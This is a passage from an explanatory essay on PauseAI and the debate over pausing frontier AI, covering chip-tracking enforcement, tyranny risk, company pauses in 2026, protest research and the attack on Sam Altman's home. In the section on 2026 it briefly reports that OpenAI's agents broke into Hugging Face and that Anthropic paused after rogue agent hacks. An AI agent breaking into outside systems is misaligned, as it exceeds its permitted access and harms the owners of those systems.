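| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless someone deliberately hides it | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket | 10 months | 79 years |
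| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 790 years |

PauseAI's ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, and a site small enough that satellites would probably miss it could pass that within a year. Two of the eight proposals set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, which a site of that size would take a lifetime to reach. A strict limit like PauseAI's GPT-4 line is therefore harder to enforce than a looser one.

Cheating on a pause also gets easier over time. If training methods improve 1.9-fold a year, the estimate from Patel and Han in the previous section, then after five years 10,000 chips could match today's 10^27 run in about four months instead of eight years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a related problem in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In the paper's model, both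 countries gain from a joint pause because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither loses ground. But each still has an incentive to advance secretly, and because computing power keeps growing while both comply, a secret project would need ever less time to reach the level at which the pause began.

Governments could slow this by restricting research as well as training, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how they might check compliance. Few people can currently advance the frontier, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so inspectors would have a limited number of people and machines to watch. But the paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research. A country could then do research in secret without recruiting any of the experts inspectors were watching.

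Koopmanschap and Barten's findings are less discouraging than the table may suggest. If every new chip went straight into a monitored building, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That is a good reason to start tracking chips now, whether or not one supports pausing now. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may see more. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out ordinary consumer chips, and they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other or consider what should happen after inspectors catch a violator.

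### Whether effective enforcement would be dangerous

Belrose objected to a successful pause as well as a failed one. She thought enforcing a worldwide ban would probably require something like a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny. In the comments on her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if the effort to establish a global pause succeeded. She put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1–2%.

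Manheim called Belrose's condition horribly underspecified, since an international body with military powers over chip production is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. He said the world had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. He could think of treaties that had failed but hardly any that had backfired. Belrose replied that her figure allowed for an ordinary treaty but that she did not expect one to be enough.

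Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny matters more here than the low estimate of extinction risk. PauseAI reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes, such as extinction, at 30% on average. If permanent tyranny is equally bad, a pause that removed this entire risk but carried Belrose's 30–40% chance of tyranny would at best break even. Belrose offered no calculation or precedent for her figure, and nuclear inspection is a precedent against it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, on which PauseAI models its proposed agency, inspects nuclear sites in many countries without governing them.

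Nuclear inspectors look for rare materials in specialised plants, and AI inspectors would begin in much the same way, with a few chip factories and very large data centres. But as the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell, they would have to inspect smaller and more ordinary buildings. PauseAI anticipates this, and would consider limiting the power of home computers if people could one day train a superintelligence on them. It would also consider banning the publication of some training algorithms, by means like those that governments use against illegal pornography. These powers are much closer to the tyranny Belrose fears than inspections of a Taiwanese factory are, so the risk of tyranny probably grows the longer a pause lasts.

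Meindertsma has been more open than his organisation to concentrating AI development. When Greenberg asked whether the leading companies should cooperate more, he described a plan, promoted by the campaign group ControlAI, to give one central organisation the sole right to build more capable models. He called that "probably a way safer world". He acknowledged that such an organisation would hold "all the power in the world" if it built superintelligence, but he preferred democratic control of that power to control by OpenAI or DeepMind.

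PauseAI does not propose a central project, because it would be a single point of failure that greedy or foolish people could exploit. Once countries have paused and the race is over, they should decide together whether to create one. This order is safer because a central project founded during a race would belong to whoever was ahead. Barten and Meindertsma had also already doubted in their op-ed that any organisation could control a superintelligence.

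### What the AI companies did in 2026

Meindertsma suspected that the heads of the leading laboratories kept going because each thought "rather me than somebody else". In the 2024 interview he appealed to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to support a pause. Two years later several companies stopped some of their work for their own reasons.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused parts of its development for two weeks, its first pause over safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, at which the company's own policy required a pause. Anthropic then paused some of its training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following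 rogue agent hacks* (2026).

A company can therefore stop alone, and a rule it set in advance can help make it do so. But OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, a small loss when the nearest Chinese rivals are months behind. OpenAI also set the rule itself and could rewrite it. Nobody has yet tried a unilateral pause long enough to test Greenberg's objection.

The companies say they need help to go further. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees,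 and Altman promised to match this. Amodei also wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that the laboratories could coordinate (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026).

Amodei's plan would start with American companies, extend to other democracies and eventually include authoritarian governments. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, notes that Amodei acknowledged how hard it would be to win China's cooperation. Barten and Meindertsma had suggested much the same order three years earlier. But Amodei wants a slower race, and writes that progress "will still seem fast".

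Before these proposals appeared, PauseAI had applauded calls for regulation from OpenAI and Google but judged what the companies proposed too weak, because competition rewards whoever cuts corners on safety. It wanted governments to impose the limits internationally. OpenAI has moved some way towards that position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. But American law would not bind a laboratory in China, and an agreement among laboratories would bind only those that joined.

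## The objection that protest looks alarmist and backfires, and the criticism from effective altruists and rationalists

A treaty that bound laboratories everywhere would need support from many governments, and Meindertsma hopes that protest will help win that support. In the Clearer Thinking interview he explained that journalists cover a demonstration, people share the coverage on social media, and others start to think and talk about the subject. He also said that many people he told about the risk of extinction went straight into denial, partly, he thought, because they saw nothing they could do about it. If they can join a protest or write to their representative, they may find the risk easier to believe.

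Press coverage came easily at first. In May 2023 seven people protested in Brussels, where Sam Altman was due to speak. Meindertsma told a journalist there that it was probably the first anti-AI protest in the world. They talked for half an hour, and Politico published an article. Once the novelty wore off, protests got almost no coverage, and by April 2024 PauseAI was focusing more on recruiting.

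The largest protest Meindertsma could recall at that point had drawn about 20 people. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched between the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to one attendee, who thought the number could be from 200 to 500. PauseAI organised the march with several other groups, so not everyone there had come to demand a pause.

Much of the criticism comes from people who share Meindertsma's fear of AI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and rationalists are an overlapping community centred on the website LessWrong. Both groups took the risk of extinction from AI seriously long before most politicians did, but many of them would rather do research or lobby quietly than protest outside offices.

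### Whether a pause is the right demand

Eevee (2024) posted *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* in November 2024 on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site. Marcus Abramovitch answered that almost any regulation slows AI down, because companies have to spend time complying with it. He argued that a register of chips, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities or security standards for model weights would have benefits beyond the delay, which a pause alone would not. He also thought a pause of any meaningful length "incredibly unlikely".

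Greg Colbourn replied that none of those rules matters unless governments are prepared to stop a company when its model crosses a red line. Yanni Kyriacos said poor odds were no reason to give up when the stakes were so high, and that effective altruists accept poor odds in other AI safety work. A third user, Jason, doubted that people worried about extinction could beat the AI companies alone. He thought few people outside that group would care about a register of chips, but many with other complaints about AI might see a pause as a win.

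Abramovitch's first point is a stronger objection to PauseAI's name than to its proposal, which includes an international agency to approve large training runs and new releases. Colbourn's reply also puts the two of them closer to agreement than either acknowledged. Governments can't stop a company at a red line without tests to show where the line is, so much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to stop now or when a test fails.

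Matthew Barnett, who had warned of an endless pause the year before, said he would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) by only 0.001 percentage points, because people would wait longer for cures and prosperity. If the delay cut the risk by 10 points, he might campaign loudly for it. Søren Elverlin thought the delay would cut the risk by about 10 points, and Colbourn thought it would cut it by at least that much.

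Among eight billion people, 10 percentage points of extinction risk is roughly 800 million expected deaths, and 0.001 points is 80,000. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a five-year delay would mean about 300 million deaths. The delay would prevent as many expected deaths if it reduced extinction risk by a little under four points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller. Nobody in the thread gave evidence for either the 10-point or the 0.001-point figure.

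### Chants, careless claims and first impressions

Abramovitch also called PauseAI's protests juvenile and said its members had called Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When Kyriacos asked for evidence, Abramovitch linked to a video, but Elverlin pointed out that nobody from PauseAI called either man evil in it. Abramovitch accepted that he might have misremembered. He could point to chants that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis are "reckless", and he still thought these chants made the cause look unserious to people who knew little about it. Ben West found "reckless" pretty tame for a protest and could imagine a successful movement chanting it.

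The LessWrong user 1a3orn had a more substantial complaint in March 2025, about accuracy. The limits in PauseAI's proposal were so low that 1a3orn could personally train a model big enough to need approval, and plenty of harmless models already exceeded the limit on exam scores. PauseAI's page on risks seemed to list every bad thing anyone had said about AI. People who want a pause but care about credibility might therefore avoid associating with PauseAI.

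One commenter replied that if protests backfired for reasons as minor as a few weak claims on a website, studies of protest would have shown it, and they hadn't. That may be true of the general public, but 1a3orn was explaining why people who already favour a pause don't join PauseAI. Someone who minds careless claims will stay away regardless of how those claims affect public opinion. PauseAI could easily fix this problem by correcting the website.

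In another LessWrong discussion, Thane Ruthenis worried that most people have never thought about extinction from AI, and that if they first hear of it from a small crowd with placards, they may dismiss it as a crank idea. Later arguments would then have to overcome that impression. Ruthenis added that a protest conveys little information, so passers-by can't tell that respected scientists share the worry. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation from Meindertsma's, replied that the fear of backfire had no evidence behind it, and that big protests grow out of small ones.

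A commenter who had taken part in German protests disputed the second half of that. He remembered campaigns over internet freedom and a railway station that had started big. Others replied that both had drawn on decades of earlier organising. One of them noted that Germany had mass protests against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident because it already had a strong environmental movement, while countries without one had almost no protests. This argument is a better defence of small protests than Elmore's, and it matches da Rui and Fournes's view that PauseAI must be ready before a triggering event. It doesn't require the protests to persuade anybody before then. Elmore's own protests in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 people.

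To grow faster, the movement has to admit people with worries other than extinction. Joseph Miller, now PauseAI's director in Britain, argued in 2024 that insisting on a perfectly careful movement would make recruitment ten times harder. Most people worry more about their jobs than about extinction, and a pause would help with both. A commenter named Rudolf cited environmentalism as a warning. It had won over the public but also fought nuclear power, which emits very little carbon, and he was unsure whether the movement had done more good than harm.

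The London march gave both of them some support. It was many times larger than PauseAI's early protests, but the attendee who estimated the crowd, and who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, was disappointed. Several speeches attacked big technology companies in general, and one speaker complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres. The attendee did not join the crowd's chant for "techbros" to get back in the basement. He might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group he disliked. A PauseAI volunteer replied that the larger turnout had been worth diluting the message a little. Whether it was depends on what people who saw or read about the march thought it was for. Meindertsma's mechanism relies on the public understanding a protest's purpose, which a coalition puts at risk.

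### What the extra time would be for

A campaign could also win attention and still make matters worse. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that this has already happened once. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which existed to warn about AI. Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence then helped inspire OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects that if campaigners now convince the American government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will develop AI for military use, as it has other powerful technologies for a century.

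Landau-Taylor also asks what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause. Campaigners assume that society will handle advanced AI better later, but he thinks American institutions are getting worse. In his view, an Eisenhower administration would have managed the arrival of such a technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. Since nobody knows when superintelligence will come or when institutions will recover, a delay could as easily move its arrival into a worse period as a better one. He would rather people devoted their careers to repairing the institutions.

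A PauseAI volunteer who runs its meetings for new members replied on LessWrong that a pause is valuable largely because of the coordination needed to get one. A treaty requires inspectors, governments that believe in it, and voters who understand AI well enough to press for it. A society with all of those would be better prepared to deal with AI when the pause ended. On the EA Forum, a commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* was sceptical of the movement's leaders but saw merit in slower progress. If AI is dangerous, it will probably cause smaller harms first, and slower progress would give people more time to learn from them.

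The second reply is better. If a delay is as likely to fall in a good political period as a bad one, politics gives no reason for or against it, and anything researchers learn in the meantime is a gain. Landau-Taylor's argument counts against a pause only if the decline continues. The volunteer's reply has a different weakness, because it describes a pause won by an informed public. Governments might instead agree to one in a panic after an accident, before the public is well informed.

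His warning about the military is harder to answer. Meindertsma's mechanism makes people take AI seriously, but they may not conclude that it should be paused. A general who hears that AI could overpower humanity may instead want to have it before anyone else does.

### Whether peaceful protest backfires

PauseAI's website says there is no evidence that protests backfire unless they are violent. But *The International PauseAI Protest*, the October 2023 post that promoted demonstrations in seven countries, leaves open whether protest would make AI safety a partisan issue, whether it would use up political capital that insiders need, and whether research reliably shows that advocacy works. It also separates the merits of a pause from the merits of demanding one. The demand could push companies to try harder on safety even if a pause would be a mistake, or make them hostile to the subject even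 if a pause would be wise.

PauseAI's claim is wrong as it stands. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in 2020 in which people read about protests that differed in how extreme they were. The extreme protests included vandalism and blocking a highway, which can be nonviolent. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme, and in five they also became less favourable to its cause. They reacted this way largely regardless of their politics.

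PauseAI doesn't block highways, though, and the evidence on lawful, peaceful protest is more encouraging. Omar Wasow (also in 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he compared places by rainfall, since rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that the violence of 1968 moved white voters 1.5–7.9% towards the Republicans. Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rainfall similarly in 2013 to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Where the weather was good on the day of its first big rallies in 2009, more people came, and Republicans did better there in the 2010 elections.

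Those were mass movements on subjects voters already had opinions about. The studies are poor evidence about what happens when 20 people bring up a danger that most passers-by have never considered, which was Ruthenis's worry. They do count against the idea that peaceful protest generally repels people.

Abramovitch feared that PauseAI makes other AI safety advocates look bad. Research on "radical flanks", the more extreme groups within a movement, mostly suggests the opposite. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Another study surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware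 of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

This only helps if people can tell the groups apart. The experiments described each group separately, but someone who sees a protest on the news may not distinguish PauseAI from a research institute or from the more radical group Stop AI.

Opinion polls show no sign of a backlash. In 2024 Meindertsma cited surveys in which about 70% of respondents wanted AI to slow down. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 pause letter and is PauseAI's largest single funder. The protests were also too small to have moved national opinion far in either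 direction.

The polls also support PauseAI less than they appear to. One user in the EA Forum thread pointed out that people can want AI to slow down for reasons other than the risk that it might kill everyone. Greenberg suggested to Meindertsma that politicians ignore such surveys because voters care more about health care and schools, and Meindertsma said Greenberg was probably right. If so, the public mostly agrees already, and protest would have to make people care enough to vote on the issue, which a few hundred marchers are far from achieving.

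### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious form of the objection is that talk of extinction may lead someone to violence. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026). By July a judge had set a date for the preliminary hearing, but it had not yet taken place. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that new details about the suspect's mental health emerged in court.

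Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and describes his activity on the server. He posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

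*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes an earlier case more closely connected to PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before founding Stop AI in 2024. Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI after suggesting that the group abandon nonviolence. OpenAI then told staff to shelter in place, because callers had warned police that he was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says that it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

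Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes critically about both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaigners for regulation together with people who want to destroy technology. He thought that blaming violence on the mere existence of such groups was wrong and that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment.

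In its defence, PauseAI extends Meindertsma's second reason for protesting. It argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that without a peaceful movement they would be alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Elmore's expulsions and the moderators' warning are examples of that restraint, but neither prevented what allegedly followed. Two cases can't show whether such groups prevent more violence than they inspire.

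Weiss-Blatt's argument also applies to many people outside PauseAI. Bestselling authors and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction too, so a frightened person would hear the message even if PauseAI closed. But PauseAI can choose how it talks about the people who build AI. Calling them "evil", the word Abramovitch wrongly remembered, would make an attack easier to justify than calling them "reckless", which criticises their conduct.

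### Opinion in late 2026

Slowing down has become a far more respectable idea since Abramovitch and the others wrote. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, observed in September that agreement was forming even at the top of the AI industry. He quoted Pachocki of OpenAI, who hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the laboratories had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. That makes it harder to dismiss PauseAI's cause as fringe, although a voluntary slowdown is much less than the treaty PauseAI wants. There is also little basis for crediting protest with the change, since OpenAI did not mention it among its reasons for its August pause.

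Activism still divides effective altruists. One supporter of PauseAI US admitted on LessWrong to feeling silly about it, because public protest lacks the prestige of research and long policy reports. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an EA Forum post about a conference that PauseAI US held in Washington, is much more positive about activism and describes the event as a reminder of the importance of courage. In the comments, readers argued about how far PauseAI should support technical safety research. One thought AI's capabilities were so far ahead that even a lot more money would probably not solve alignment in time.

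Some protesters have gone further than marching. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how ready they are to take drastic measures. A human barricade would be much closer to the protests that lost support in Feinberg's experiments than a hunger strike is, because a hunger strike endangers the striker and disrupts very little.
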